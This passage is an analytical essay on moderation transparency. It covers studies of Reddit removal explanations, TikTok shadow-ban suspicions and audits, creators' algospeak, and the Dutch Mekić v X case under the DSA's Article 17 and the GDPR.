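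Other papers disagree about what the study found on later posting. Zhou and colleagues cite it as evidence that explanations can encourage people to stay engaged. But *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) reports that users who received explanations went on to post less. Jhaver is also the first author of the original study, so this account is more reliable. It doesn't fit well with the survey, in which users who received explanations said they were slightly more willing to post again.

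The 42% who hadn't noticed their removal may explain the mismatch. A removal can't discourage an author who doesn't know about it, so authors may post less after an explained removal because the explanation alerts them to it. If so, a platform that wants people to keep posting has an incentive not to tell them about removals, and the authors it keeps this way don't know that nobody can see their removed posts. The drop in posting could also explain some of the drop in removals, since people who post less have fewer posts to remove.

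Shan and Qiu (2026), in *Balancing Acts*, studied about 10,000 users in 40 subreddits. According to Alsup, users whose posts were removed broke fewer rules afterwards and received more upvotes, and both effects were stronger when moderators had given a reason or pointed to a guideline. Upvotes measure what a community likes, and a subreddit devoted to a false belief may like posts that repeat it.

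### People who saw someone else's removal explained

When a moderator explains a removal in a public comment, other people in the discussion can read the explanation too. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha studied these bystanders using 85.5 million posts from two large subreddits, r/AskReddit and r/science, between December 2021 and December 2022. They also collected posts from r/politics and r/technology but had to exclude them because moderators there had explained no removals.

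The team had no record of what people read, so it assumed that anyone who commented in a discussion containing an explanation in June 2022 had seen it. It matched these bystanders with other users who had similar histories and compared their activity over the following six months. Bystanders posted more, by 0.453 on the team's measure of posting frequency in r/AskReddit and by 0.025 in r/science. Comments also made up a larger share of what they wrote, but moderators removed their posts at the same rate as the matched users' posts.

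The increase in posting may come from how the team chose its groups. Bystanders had to be active on the day they counted as having seen an explanation. The comparison users only had to have posted within the previous six months, and the team assigned each a random date. Some had probably lost interest in the subreddit by then, which would make the bystanders look more active whether or not explanations had any effect. Some bystanders may also have left the discussion before the explanation appeared.

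The finding that removals didn't change is harder to dismiss, and it conflicts with Shan and Qiu, who found that users seemed to learn from other people's removals as well as their own. The rules people break may account for some of the difference. A reader who sees why a moderator removed a joke from r/science learns about the rule on jokes, but little about the subreddit's other rules.

Jhaver, Rathi and Saha recommend public explanations because a removal may have many onlookers besides the post's author. In *Transparency in moderation really matters*, an online discussion of the 32-million-post study, one forum moderator argued that people hate public correction even more than moderation itself, and that someone shamed over an honest mistake may hold a grudge for years. But a public reason from a misinformation filter would let everyone who had already read the claim see what was wrong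 with it, which a private message can't do.

### Bots, named moderators and team accounts

Zhou and colleagues collected 11.8 million explained removals from January 2021 to December 2025 by searching for moderators' comments that contained typical removal phrases and addressed a user by name. They classed an account as a bot if its username contained "bot" or "auto", and as a team account if it contained "modteam". They assumed people ran the other accounts.

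| | Bots | Personal accounts | Team accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained removals | 10.2 million | 1.07 million | 0.56 million |
| Share about the author's account or the post's format | 73% | 29% | 35% |
| Self-censorship score, compared with bots | | 0.072 higher | 0.085 higher |
| Compliance score, compared with bots | | 0.045 lower | 0.078 lower |

To see what these scores mean, it helps to work through them. The team first measured how much an author's posting changed, using the natural logarithm:

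x = log(posts after the removal ÷ (posts before it + 1))

The 1 stands for the removed post. The team then turned x into a self-censorship score between 0 and 1:

self-censorship = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1.443 × (x + 1.846)))

The score reaches one half when posting falls to about 16% of its earlier level, a drop that only one Reddit user in 20 would normally show. Resistance depends on the author's later removals as a share of later posts and removals combined. It stays near zero until that share approaches one half. (The printed formula has a slope of 0.2, but the text gives 20, and only 20 reproduces the median that the team reports.) Finally:

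compliance = (1 − self-censorship) × (1 − resistance)

Take an author who had written nine posts before the one that moderators removed.

| What the author does next | Self-censorship | Resistance | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts 10 times, no more removals | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| Posts 8 times, two more removals | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| Posts 5 times, no more removals | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.84 |
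| Posts once, no more removals | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.34 |

The author who has two more posts removed scores higher on compliance than the one who posts five times without breaking a rule. For most people, then, "compliance" here means continuing to post, and the finding that bots get more compliance largely means that fewer people stop posting after a comment from a bot. The team could see only removals with a comment, so a later removal without one would presumably count in the author's favour.

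Zhou and colleagues think that people see a bot's message as applying a rule and a moderator's message as a personal judgement. They suggest that team accounts do worst because they seem neither human nor automatic, so posters see nobody to appeal to. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't ask any posters what they thought.

A simpler explanation may be that bots get the easy cases. More than half of their removals concerned the author's account, often because it was new or had too little karma, and an author in that position knows what to do next. Someone with no earlier posts also can't show much of a decline, because a single later post is enough to keep x at zero. The difference between removals by bots and by people appeared for every type of violation and was widest for harmful or illegal content, so the mix of cases can't explain all of it. But even among harmful posts, bots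 may catch the ones with a banned word and leave the arguable ones to people.

These findings don't show whether giving a reason is better than removing a post without one, because every author in the data had received an explanation. Silent removals leave no comment, so the team could not find them. The search also missed reasons sent by private message or tag, which made up 42% of the explanations in the 2019 survey.

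### When longer explanations went wrong

Zhou and colleagues also measured the language of the explanations, using software that counts types of words, and compared it with what authors did next. Longer and more elaborate explanations were associated with more resistance. The link was weak for problems with an author's account (a slope of 0.19) but stronger for low-quality content (0.80) and harmful or illegal content (0.90). The low-quality category is the most relevant here because it includes missing sources and potential misinformation, although these made up only about three in ten of its posts in the team's list of reasons.

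They think a long justification makes an intervention seem more serious and provokes people to push back. They advise short, friendly messages for serious violations and step-by-step reasoning for procedural ones. Messages with more logical connectives were associated with less resistance for formatting mistakes, perhaps because the poster could follow the argument and fix the post, but with more resistance for account problems.

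Message length may partly stand in for other factors. The team's length measure also rose with negations such as "not" and "never", so long messages often contained more prohibitions. Moderators probably also write longer messages to people who have already argued with them. Messages with more causal language, which give reasons, were associated with less resistance overall. The resistance score hardly changes until an author has nearly as many later removals as posts, so the result mainly reflects a small group of persistent offenders. It doesn't show that a sincere author with a mistaken claim would react badly to three sentences of evidence.

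Kizilcec's small experiment did randomly assign how much detail learners saw. Those with disappointing grades reacted similarly, losing trust when they saw the raw marks as well as the procedure.

### Who writes the reasons, and when

If bots explain removals at least as well as people do, moderators could save a lot of work. In Georgia Tech's *Cleaning Up the Community*, Jhaver asks whether it is fair to expect volunteers to write explanations on top of their other work. Automated moderation can also spare them from reading the posts. S. Shyam Sundar, quoted by Penn State, sees an ethical need for it because human moderators otherwise face a constant stream of harmful material.

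*When AI moderates online content* (Molina and Sundar, 2022) tested whether people would trust a content moderation system more if they could influence it. The researchers told 676 participants that AI, people or both together had decided whether to flag a post. Some participants learned nothing about how the classification worked, some could see how it worked, and some could also suggest changes to it. According to Zhou and colleagues' summary, trust depended on what the named source brought to mind, and being able to give feedback increased people's sense of control.

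The Reddit results fit the idea that a source's name triggers assumptions, since post authors may have associated bots with rules and people with opinions. Molina and Sundar assigned the sources at random, so a different mix of cases can't explain their findings, though it might explain the Reddit results. But their participants were evaluating decisions in an experiment, and the chance to make suggestions may seem less generous to someone whose own post was removed. A sense of control is also worth little if the platform ignores the suggestions.

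A platform can also tell users why a post would be removed before they submit it. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) describes an experiment in which some Reddit users saw guidance about a subreddit's rules while preparing a post. AutoModerator removed 34.9% fewer of their posts, and Reddit's own administrators removed 9.2% fewer. Removals by the subreddits' moderators did not change significantly.

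Some users may have seen that a post would break the rules and given up. Others may have changed a few words to get past AutoModerator, leaving human moderators to catch the post later. When a rule covers titles or tags, moderators want users to edit the post until it passes. But an author who learns that a misinformation filter flags the phrase "miracle cure" can delete the phrase and keep the false claim.

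## TikTok: how users test for hidden demotion

A TikTok user who suspects a video has been demoted has only its view count as evidence, unlike a Reddit user whose post has vanished.

View counts are hard to interpret. Most views on TikTok come through the For You feed, where software picks videos for people who may not follow the account, so even a large following doesn't guarantee an audience. A video may do badly because its first viewers swiped past it, or because the joke wasn't funny. People who post regularly, known as creators, never learn whether the software penalized a video or the video was just bad, according to The Star's *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025).

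Little of the evidence from TikTok is about misinformation. Creators mostly suspect penalties for swearing, sex education, politics or their own identity. But a video that TikTok demotes as misinformation would look the same to its creator as one demoted for nudity or one that was simply unpopular.

### Who suspects a shadow ban

The best-known figures come from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights group. Its *Social Media Shadowbanning Survey* (2022), with a questionnaire dated November 2021, covered just over a thousand American social media users. About 9.2% believed that a platform had shadow banned them in the past year, with 8.1% for Facebook and 3.2% for TikTok, according to MediaPost's *Almost 10% Of Social Media Users Suspect They Were Shadowbanned*. CDT reported that these users were disproportionately male, Republican, Hispanic or non-cisgender.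 They most often blamed their political views (39%) or their positions on social issues (29%), though those two percentages are based on only about a hundred people.

*Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (Ungless, Markl and Ross, 2024) surveyed 627 people in Britain who had posted on TikTok. Of these, 12.8% said TikTok had removed something they posted, and 14.1% said it had suppressed something by limiting its reach. The second figure is far above CDT's 3.2%, partly because everyone in the British survey had posted videos. The questionnaire also gave a very low view count as one possible sign of suppression, which encouraged people to infer suppression from low views, the inference that is in doubt.

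Respondents with disabilities had about 2.7 times the odds of reporting suppression, and non-white respondents about twice the odds, after the researchers controlled for other aspects of identity. But identity explained little of the variation between people (R² = 0.06), and straight men reported more suppression than straight women. Of 45 Black respondents, nine reported suppression and five reported removal, while white respondents reported the two about equally. The survey data don't show whether TikTok was more likely to suppress Black users' videos than remove them, or whether Black users had more reason to expect bad treatment and so interpreted low view counts as suppression.

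The best-known folk theory about TikTok is that it filters creators by who they are. Earlier interviewers called this the Identity Strainer Theory (reviewed by Ungless and colleagues). Users told them that TikTok held back videos because of the creator's race, disability, body size, sexuality or politics, and favoured other creators. Some theories are instead about particular words and topics. In the British survey, respondents were most confident that TikTok's software censored violence meant to shock (3.88 on a five-point scale) and least confident that it censored posts about Covid (2.89), the topic closest to misinformation. Among those who said TikTok had suppressed some "other" kind of content, about a third didn't know why.

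Respondents' beliefs did not closely match their own experiences. Nonbinary respondents were more convinced than men that TikTok censors posts about social justice, although they were not significantly more likely to report having lost such posts. Ungless and colleagues suspect that some beliefs come from watching what happens to others. University of Michigan School of Information's *Shadowbanning* (2024) describes marginalised users who test one another's suspicions and share the results, which the researchers call "collaborative algorithm investigation". Sharing results could expose a wrong theory, but only if users also share the tests that found nothing.

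### Comparing view counts

CDT's respondents most often diagnosed a shadow ban from a fall in engagement (44%), followed by checking from a second account (42%). Some creators try different wording to see what TikTok lets through, or ask friends to search for them. Elemi's users could not run such experiments, so they guessed at a filter's rules from profiles and tone.

A comparison of view counts usually proves much less than it seems to. Suppose that Millbrook Watch, the invented account that reported the bridge closure, also posts videos. Its last ten, about markets, dogs and roadworks, got these views:

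310, 480, 220, 1,900, 350, 640, 270, 9,400, 410, 530

The next video criticises the council and gets 290 views. That is 35% below the median of the first ten videos, which is 445 (halfway between the fifth and sixth highest counts). It is 80% below their average of 1,451, but a single hit accounts for most of that average. Two of the first ten got fewer views than the council video. If the council video were no different from the others, it would land among the lowest three of the eleven about 27% of the time (3 ÷ 11).

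A better test would use ten pairs of near-identical videos, one captioned with the normal spelling and the other with "c0uncil", and a coin toss to decide which goes up first. If the spelling made no difference, the altered version would get more views in at least nine of the ten pairs only about 1% of the time. Such a result would be good evidence that the word "council" reduces views, and viewers' boredom with councils couldn't explain it because both videos have the same subject. Few creators would go to this trouble, and followers might not enjoy seeing each video twice.

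Most people test in reverse, starting with a low view count and then looking for something in the video that might have caused it. They don't look for a penalty when a political video does well.

### An audit of 67 political accounts

Researchers and campaigners make the same comparison with thousands of posts. In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (July 2026), Ibrahim and Girmay tested whether more observations make the comparison more reliable.

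They chose 67 accounts that took opposing sides on Donald Trump, on Israel and Palestine, or on American immigration enforcement. The accounts had between about 2,500 and 22 million followers. From 3 to 28 April 2026, a program recorded the public counts on their videos every hour, which produced 556,946 readings of 2,753 videos. Three language models voted on which videos were about the chosen topics. Ibrahim and Girmay measured reach as views per thousand followers:

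reach = 1,000 × views ÷ followers

The researchers first pooled all the readings, as they say much of the existing work does. Anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian accounts appeared to get less reach than their opponents. For Israel and Palestine, the probability of so large a gap arising by chance was 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷, and for Trump it was too small for the software to represent.

They then gave each account one value, the median of its videos' peak reach, and compared accounts. The gap is now the share of pairings in which the account from the first side has the higher median, minus the share in which it has the lower one. It can range from −1 to 1, and a gap of 0.06 means the first side's account has the higher median about 53% of the time.

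| Topic | Accounts compared | Gap in reach | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 17 for, 14 against | 0.08 | −0.34 to 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Israel and Palestine | 13 pro-Israel, 12 pro-Palestinian | 0.06 | −0.41 to 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Immigration enforcement | 6 for, 5 against | 0.07 | −0.67 to 0.73 | 0.93 |

The evidence of suppression disappeared because hourly readings of the same video were nearly identical. The 173,050 readings on the three topics held about as much information as 960 separate videos, and those came from a few dozen accounts. If Millbrook Watch's author checked the council video every hour for four days, they would have about a hundred low readings, all from one unpopular video.

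To check this, Ibrahim and Girmay shuffled the accounts between sides at random, which removed any real difference. The pooled test still found a "significant" gap 95% of the time. The account-level test found one 4% of the time, close to the expected 5%.

The two sides also differed in ways unrelated to their opinions. The typical pro-Palestinian account had 274,000 followers, and the typical pro-Israel account had 75,000. Views on that topic hardly rose with followers, so an account ten times as large could get the same views and score a tenth of the reach. The program also first recorded pro-Palestinian videos within a median of one hour after posting, but pro-Israel videos after a median of 128 hours, when they had had time to collect views. Creators can make the same mistakes if they expect views to grow in proportion to followers, or compare yesterday's video with one from last month.

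The audit makes a convincing case against the pooled method but gives weaker evidence that TikTok treats both sides alike. Ibrahim and Girmay say it rules out moderate-to-large differences in reach, but the intervals for Trump and for Israel and Palestine include gaps of 0.33 and 0.47, which count as medium and large by a common rule of thumb. The design would also have missed a real gap of 0.5 about a third of the time.

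A separate analysis of individual videos, adjusted for followers and age, was even less conclusive. Videos from pro-Trump accounts got an estimated 2.3 times as many views as those from anti-Trump accounts, with a plausible range from 0.9 to 6 times. A stricter test gave a p-value of 0.22, so chance could easily explain the difference, but so could a penalty large enough to matter to any creator.

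Ibrahim and Girmay found that anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos drew more likes, shares and saves per view. They think an unusually engaged audience explains the impression of a shadow ban better than suppression does. A creator who gets enthusiastic reactions but modest views might well conclude that TikTok is hiding the video from other people. Demotion could produce the same pattern, though, because showing a video to loyal followers and few strangers would lower its views and raise its reactions per view. Ibrahim and Girmay accept that high engagement doesn't rule out suppression, and say that settling the question would require TikTok's own logs or experiments run inside the platform.

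The audit also compared political sides, so it would not detect a penalty that fell equally on all political videos. It was not designed to identify the demotion of a single post, which is what a creator usually complains about.

### Tests with a yes-or-no answer

Some restrictions can be checked without counting views. Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, built a program that visited more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles in April 2020. It looked for direct proof of reduced visibility: accounts missing from search suggestions, accounts missing from search results even under their exact names, and tweets that Twitter had replaced with a message saying they were unavailable.

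Twitter had blamed such problems on bugs. Le Merrer and colleagues reasoned that a random bug would spread restricted accounts evenly. They mapped the people around randomly chosen users by following replies and retweets. Across these groups, 2.34% of accounts were restricted, so a group of 703 should have contained about 16, but one contained about 319. The chance of that under a random bug is around 10⁻³¹⁵. Accounts with a restricted contact were nearly four times as likely to be restricted, and a model in which restrictions spread between contacts, like an infection, fitted the data better than the random one.

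The clustering rules out a random bug, but a bug that affected accounts posting many links would also produce clusters, because people who behave alike talk to each other. So would a sensible rule against spam. The clusters show that something about these users or their behaviour mattered, but not what it was or whether Twitter intended it. The tests also couldn't detect a tweet that Twitter had only ranked lower, which is the kind of demotion TikTok creators fear most.

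Reddit users who suspect an account-wide shadow ban can check by posting to the subreddit r/ShadowBan, where a bot replies saying whether the account has one. Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari (2023), in *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories*, counted 94,173 such posts over a decade, of which only 3.4% came from users with a shadow ban. In a survey that asked 500 users what had made them suspicious, 16% gave lower engagement than expected, the most common of the effects they took for signs of a ban.

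Some of those wrong suspicions were partly right, because a moderator who removes a post without notice has hidden it even if the account isn't banned. A removed post was the survey's next most common cue (10.6%). Other users may have posted out of curiosity. Even so, a figure of 96.6% means that many users could have been mistaken, on a site where shadow bans are common enough to have their own help forum.

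### When the denials were wrong

Creators can reply that platforms have denied restrictions that turned out to exist, and that outsiders can't inspect the ranking software.

*Dialing it Back* (Kojah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Instagram apologised to pole dancers after admitting that it had suppressed some hashtags and content. Its chief executive later said that "shadowbanning is not a thing", but the company then admitted limiting the visibility of certain content, including posts that showed people's bodies. In December 2019, Twitter said "we don't do it", according to The Daily Dot's *Report says shadowbanning is real*. Four months later, Le Merrer and colleagues used a program to find tens of thousands of accounts that Twitter was hiding in some way. Such denials may be honest if a company uses the term only for posts nobody else can see, but few users would draw that distinction.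 A Dutch court has since confirmed a shadow ban on X, Twitter's successor.

TikTok's record supports the Identity Strainer Theory. In 2019 the German news site Netzpolitik published leaked documents showing that TikTok's moderators deliberately limited the reach of videos featuring disabled people, among others. Ungless and colleagues write that the practice seems to have continued after TikTok was criticised for it. The Conversation's *What is shadowbanning?* lists later cases: TikTok apologised in 2020 over its handling of Black Lives Matter content, users reported in 2021 that having the word "Black" in a profile got it flagged as inappropriate, and in 2022 keywords related to LGBTQ+ people turned out to be restricted. TikTok and Twitter blamed glitches for the most prominent incidents, according to *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem*, which also describes a patent granted to Facebook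 in 2015 for hiding a comment from everyone except the person who wrote it. The patent doesn't show that Facebook uses the method, but Facebook and YouTube have acknowledged reducing the reach of what they call "borderline content", according to Gillespie's *Do Not Recommend* (2022).

A platform's denial is therefore poor evidence. The question is how much this helps a creator whose latest video flopped. Suppose that TikTok demotes 5% of a creator's videos, that 90% of the demoted ones land among the creator's lowest counts, and that 27% of ordinary ones do too, as in the Millbrook example. The chance that a low-scoring video was demoted is then:

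(0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.27) ≈ 15%

If the creator has good reason to think TikTok demotes 20% of such videos, perhaps because of the leaked rules, the estimated probability that this one was demoted rises to about 45%. The history of denials can justify a higher starting estimate, as it would have for a disabled creator in 2019. But the view count adds little evidence in either case.

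These restrictions came to light because journalists obtained documents, companies admitted to them, researchers searched for accounts by name, and users typed a word and saw the app reject it. Such checks give definite answers, so a creator who wants evidence would do better to have several people search for the exact account name than to study a graph of views. Finding the account doesn't rule out demotion in the For You feed, though.

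Platforms could tell users about restrictions so that they don't have to test for them. Since December 2022, Instagram users have been able to check in their settings whether their posts or profile are ineligible for recommendation, and to appeal. Kojah and colleagues report criticism that this merely renames shadow banning, since the same kinds of content lose their audience. That is a fair criticism of the rules, but users can now find out that a restriction exists and contest it. Suchow and colleagues suggest that a platform could also reduce false suspicion by stating publicly whether it uses shadow bans. After so many denials, though, few people would probably believe a platform that said it didn't.

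### What creators change

Suspicion of hidden demotion affects what people post, even when the suspicion is wrong. Alex Pearlman, a comedian and political commentator with millions of followers, told The Star that algorithmic censorship is a constant presence in his work. Some users who want to go viral avoid certain topics.

Others keep the topic but disguise the words, such as writing "seggs" for "sex", a practice called algospeak. Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023), in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, concluded from interviews that this helps creators avoid penalties but often gets in the way of making good videos. *Algospeak as Register-Potential* (2026) examines how users now combine altered words with other ways of conveying meaning.

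Newsrooms also try to avoid moderation. Erika Marzano of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that TikTok sometimes flags the broadcaster's videos on drug policy or extremism almost immediately. Her team puts symbols, numbers and asterisks into sensitive words but avoids substitute words, which may make sense only in one language or group. A flag is at least a visible response, so Deutsche Welle has better evidence for its theory about what triggers moderation than a creator who relies on view counts.

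Kojah and colleagues followed eight marginalised creators through diaries and interviews, and describe the unpaid work of avoiding shadow bans, including worry, misdirected effort and helping one another. This work did not remove their uncertainty. Workarounds such as altered spellings are hard to give up, because creators will credit the spelling when a video does well and can suppose that the software has learned it when a video fails.

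If the platform trains its misinformation filter to treat disguised words as a warning sign, the filter will also catch accurate videos whose creators disguised words because they expected a penalty.

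## Mekić v X: a user who went to court for an explanation

Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral researcher and privacy activist, learned of his shadow ban in October 2023 when other X users told him they could no longer find his account. Anyone could confirm the restriction by searching for his name on X, whereas TikTok creators have to infer hidden demotion from view counts. It took Mekić another three months to find out the cause, and by then he had two lawsuits under way.

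The filter that hid him looked for child sexual abuse material, not misinformation. The case is still relevant to misinformation filters because the EU law he relied on covers any restriction that a platform imposes because a post is illegal or breaks the platform's rules, including a ban on misleading posts. The mistake was easier to establish than most errors about misinformation because X itself concluded that the post was harmless, and nobody had to decide whether a claim was true.

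### Which post set off the filter

On 11 October, Mekić posted a link to an article by the Dutch broadcaster NOS about a proposed EU regulation against child abuse material. The post quoted a critic who objected to scanning the chats of hundreds of millions of people to catch a relatively small number of criminals. It also contained the Dutch word for child pornography, apparently in the article's headline. X's software flagged the post and restricted the account the same day.

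According to the English translation of the judgment by the Court of Amsterdam (2024), X's representative told Mekić that the post of 11 October had prompted the restriction. Some reports point to a different post. Leiden University (2025) reported that the ban came shortly after Mekić posted about his own opinion piece in the newspaper *de Volkskrant*. Golunova (2024), in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*, also names a post that criticised the European Commission for misleading the public. The opinion piece is dated 13 October, two days after the restriction began, so it can't have been the cause.

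The confusion is understandable, because the timing made it look as if X had punished Mekić for criticising the Commission. His opinion piece accused the Commission of running a disinformation campaign, and on the day it appeared another user reported that his account had vanished from search. Mekić also considered outside pressure, and asked X for any correspondence with "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports platforms must handle first. X later told him that no third party had prompted the restriction.

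### Three months of replies

During the restriction, X stopped suggesting Mekić's account to people trying to mention him, left his posts out of search results and kept them out of the timelines of people who didn't follow him. A further review found the restriction unjustified, and X lifted it on 16 October. X did not tell him when it began or when it ended. He went to court over the restriction on 24 October, after it had ended.

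X's first reply was a standard message saying that a specialist would review his request and "may get back to you in select cases". A month later, X sent a general description of its system, in which software analyses posts that may be associated with child sexual exploitation and may restrict their reach or temporarily restrict the whole account. X added that it had safeguards meant to spare journalists and researchers. Those safeguards failed to protect Mekić, a researcher whom X later described in court as a journalist.

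This explained how X's system worked but didn't tell Mekić what he most needed to know, whether X had restricted him. The disappointed learners in Kizilcec's study trusted a grading system more after reading about its procedure, but they already knew their grade. Mekić first got an explanation about a specific post on 12 January 2024, when X's lawyers identified the post in a letter and admitted that it had broken no rule.

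### What a statement of reasons must contain

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires a platform to give an author a clear and specific statement of reasons when it restricts their content because the content is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. This covers removal, demotion and other limits on visibility, as well as suspended payments, services and accounts. The platform must provide the statement by the date the restriction takes effect, even if the author doesn't ask for it.

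X's letter came three months late and was still incomplete.

| What Article 17 requires | What X had told Mekić by 12 January 2024 |
|---|---|
| The kind of restriction and, where relevant, its territory and duration | That it was temporary and had ended after a few days, but not its extent or exact dates |
| The facts relied on, including whether anyone reported the post | The text of the post, and that no third party had prompted the restriction |
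| Whether software detected the post or made the decision | That X scans posts automatically |
| The law or rule involved, and why the post breaks it | That the measures target child sexual exploitation, and that the post did not break the rules |
| How the author can contest the decision | Nothing |

Article 17 also requires the information to be precise enough for the author to use those remedies. For the invented bridge post, a statement might read: "We have been showing your post to fewer people throughout the EU since 9 a.m. and will continue until further notice. Our software found that it contradicts the council's road page, which lists Mill Road bridge as open. Nobody reported it. We applied our rule against false information about public services. You can appeal to us, go to an independent dispute body or go to court."

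The exceptions are narrow. A platform doesn't have to provide a statement if it has no electronic contact details for the author, if the content is deceptive high-volume commercial material (in practice, spam), or if the platform is carrying out an official order against illegal content. These exceptions would not cover an ordinary user's accurate post about a bridge.

However, much of what people wonder about falls outside the article. It protects authors, so it doesn't entitle readers to an explanation of why a post disappeared from their feed. A warning label that leaves a post's reach unchanged probably doesn't count as a restriction on visibility. A video that is merely unpopular has broken no rule, so its creator gets no notice and still can't rule out an undisclosed penalty.

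### The ruling of July 2024

Mekić represented himself under the European Small Claims Procedure, which handles claims of up to €5,000. He asked for $1.87, the cost of six days of his $9.68 monthly subscription. He also asked the court to declare that X had broken its contract and the DSA, and to order X to explain the restriction and provide a proper point of contact.

X first argued that the case was too complex for the small claims procedure and worth far more than €5,000, given the cost of a new contact point and the ruling's possible effect on other cases. The judge answered that only the value of the individual claim counts, because otherwise almost any small claim against a large company would be too big for the procedure.

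On the contract, X said that Mekić could still use the service's main functions and that its terms let it withdraw paid features at any time and for any reason. The judge found those terms unfair under EU consumer law, so X could not rely on them. Fighting child pornography was important enough to justify intervention, but this post contained none, so X had no valid reason for the restriction.

X then argued that Article 17 didn't apply, because it had restricted an account and not any "specific information". The judge replied that hiding a whole account also hides the posts in it. It also didn't matter that few of X's 64 million European users would have searched for Mekić that week. X also pointed to its three messages. But it could not prove that Mekić had received the one from November, which was too general anyway, and the other two left out required information.

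The judge concluded that X had breached Article 17 but refused to issue a formal declaration, because Mekić now knew the reasons, had claimed no harm from the breach, and so had no remaining interest in one. For the same reason, the judge refused to order a new statement of reasons. Golunova's summary that the court "declared" a violation of Article 17 is therefore too strong. In the formal orders, the judge declared a breach of contract, awarded the $1.87, and gave X two weeks to provide a contact point or pay €100 a day, up to €100,000.

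Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, calls this the first ruling on shadow banning under Article 17, as far as he knows, and the first award of damages under the DSA. But the judge based the $1.87 on the contract, so the ruling doesn't settle how much a missing explanation is worth in damages. A platform can avoid an order to explain by staying silent until someone sues and then giving its reasons before the hearing. That weakens Article 17, which is supposed to give users an explanation before a dispute begins.

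### The data-access case

Mekić had also asked X for all the personal data it held about him. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to this data and to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. X replied by pointing to parts of its privacy policy. In an order issued a day before the other judgment, Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024), the same court under its Dutch name, held that this reply left him with a puzzle to solve instead of an overview of his data.

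X argued that the decision was not automated, since people had set the system's parameters. The court rejected this argument because no person had taken part in the decision to restrict the account. The system selected posts based on certain words and imposed the restriction by itself. A later review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer looks at all the relevant data and has the power to change the outcome.

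The GDPR's right to an explanation applies only if the automated decision has legal consequences or affects the person significantly. Mekić met this test because he used the account to promote himself professionally, and because being linked to child abuse could have had serious consequences, such as a report to the American organisation NCMEC and trouble entering the United States. An author whose post about a bridge reached fewer people for a day might not meet it. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act has no such threshold, so it is more useful to most people whose posts a misinformation filter demotes.

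The court ordered X to disclose the factors behind the decision in enough detail for Mekić to understand the reasons and contest them. He was also entitled to know the logic behind the decision, its importance and its expected consequences. X had to hand over any reputation scores and labels attached to his account. It denied using them, but screenshots Mekić submitted made the court doubt this. X also had to give him his entries in Guano, an internal system that logs every action taken on an account in chronological order.

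Mekić had no right to the algorithm itself and hadn't asked for it. The court also refused his request for information about blacklists because he could not show he was on one, and it accepted X's denial that it had reported him to NCMEC. X faced a penalty of €4,000 for each day it failed to comply.

In August 2024, X offered Mekić some of the information if he signed a non-disclosure agreement, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions*. He refused. X then asked the court to cancel or reduce the penalties, arguing that it had done all it could. In March 2025, the court found that X could have complied and had chosen not to. If the penalty had run without a break since mid-September, it would have reached roughly €770,000 by then, though Mekić had told X that he would not collect it for the time being.

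### What the Court of Appeal made X disclose

X eventually released the Guano notes with large parts blacked out, and appealed. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the uncensored notes and considered each of X's objections. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) describes the outcome of the court's April 2026 ruling.

| What X had blacked out | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Content labels, such as "not suitable for work" | Disclose | X could not explain how showing them to this user would help anyone get round its systems |
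| Advertising labels | Disclose | They showed a level of reliability and left the system's logic hidden |
| Spam-filter labels | Disclose | There were few of them, and some were out of date |
| Account security data | Disclose | They added little to what Mekić already knew |
| Technical data | Disclose | X raised only general objections |
| Exact times of automated actions | Give the day only | Knowing how fast the systems react could help people who run bots |
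| Employees' names | Withhold | They are other people's personal data, and Mekić had no interest in them |

MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026) reported that Mekić had received only about 10% of his data before the ruling. It described the outcome as full access, which is nearly right, but the court made two exceptions. It let X keep details secret only where X could say who would misuse them and how, not where X merely asserted that misuse was possible.

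The Dutch state secretary for justice told members of parliament that the ruling applied existing law to one set of facts and did not reinterpret the right of access (van Bruggen, 2026, *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*). She agreed, however, that it shows companies can refuse access only in exceptional circumstances.

### Would explanations cost too much?

X told the small-claims judge that it had too many posts to send a statement of reasons for every restriction. The judge replied that X had offered no evidence for this, and that the DSA requires more transparency from large platforms than from small ones. Leerssen, who had raised the same concern in his own work, adds that Article 17 contains no general exception for disproportionate measures. He suggests that judges could exempt the most trivial restrictions or read the spam exception broadly if the burden became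 excessive. He considers the problem mostly theoretical for now, because platforms explain far too little.

*Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen* (Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš, 2025), an expert opinion written for the appeal, cites X's report on moderation in the Netherlands from October 2024 to March 2025. X took 1,506 actions on legal grounds and 4,532,028 under its own terms, of which 4,415,694 concerned spam and platform manipulation. That leaves about 118,000 other actions in six months, or roughly 650 a day. Software that has already recorded which rule it applied to which post could fill in that many notices without much trouble.

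This argument is weaker on spam. Not all platform manipulation is commercial, so some of those 4.4 million actions presumably require a statement as well. The platform also decides what counts as spam. If its software mistakes an accurate post for part of a spam campaign, the author may get no notice, and so no chance to point out the error.

### Would explanations help evaders?

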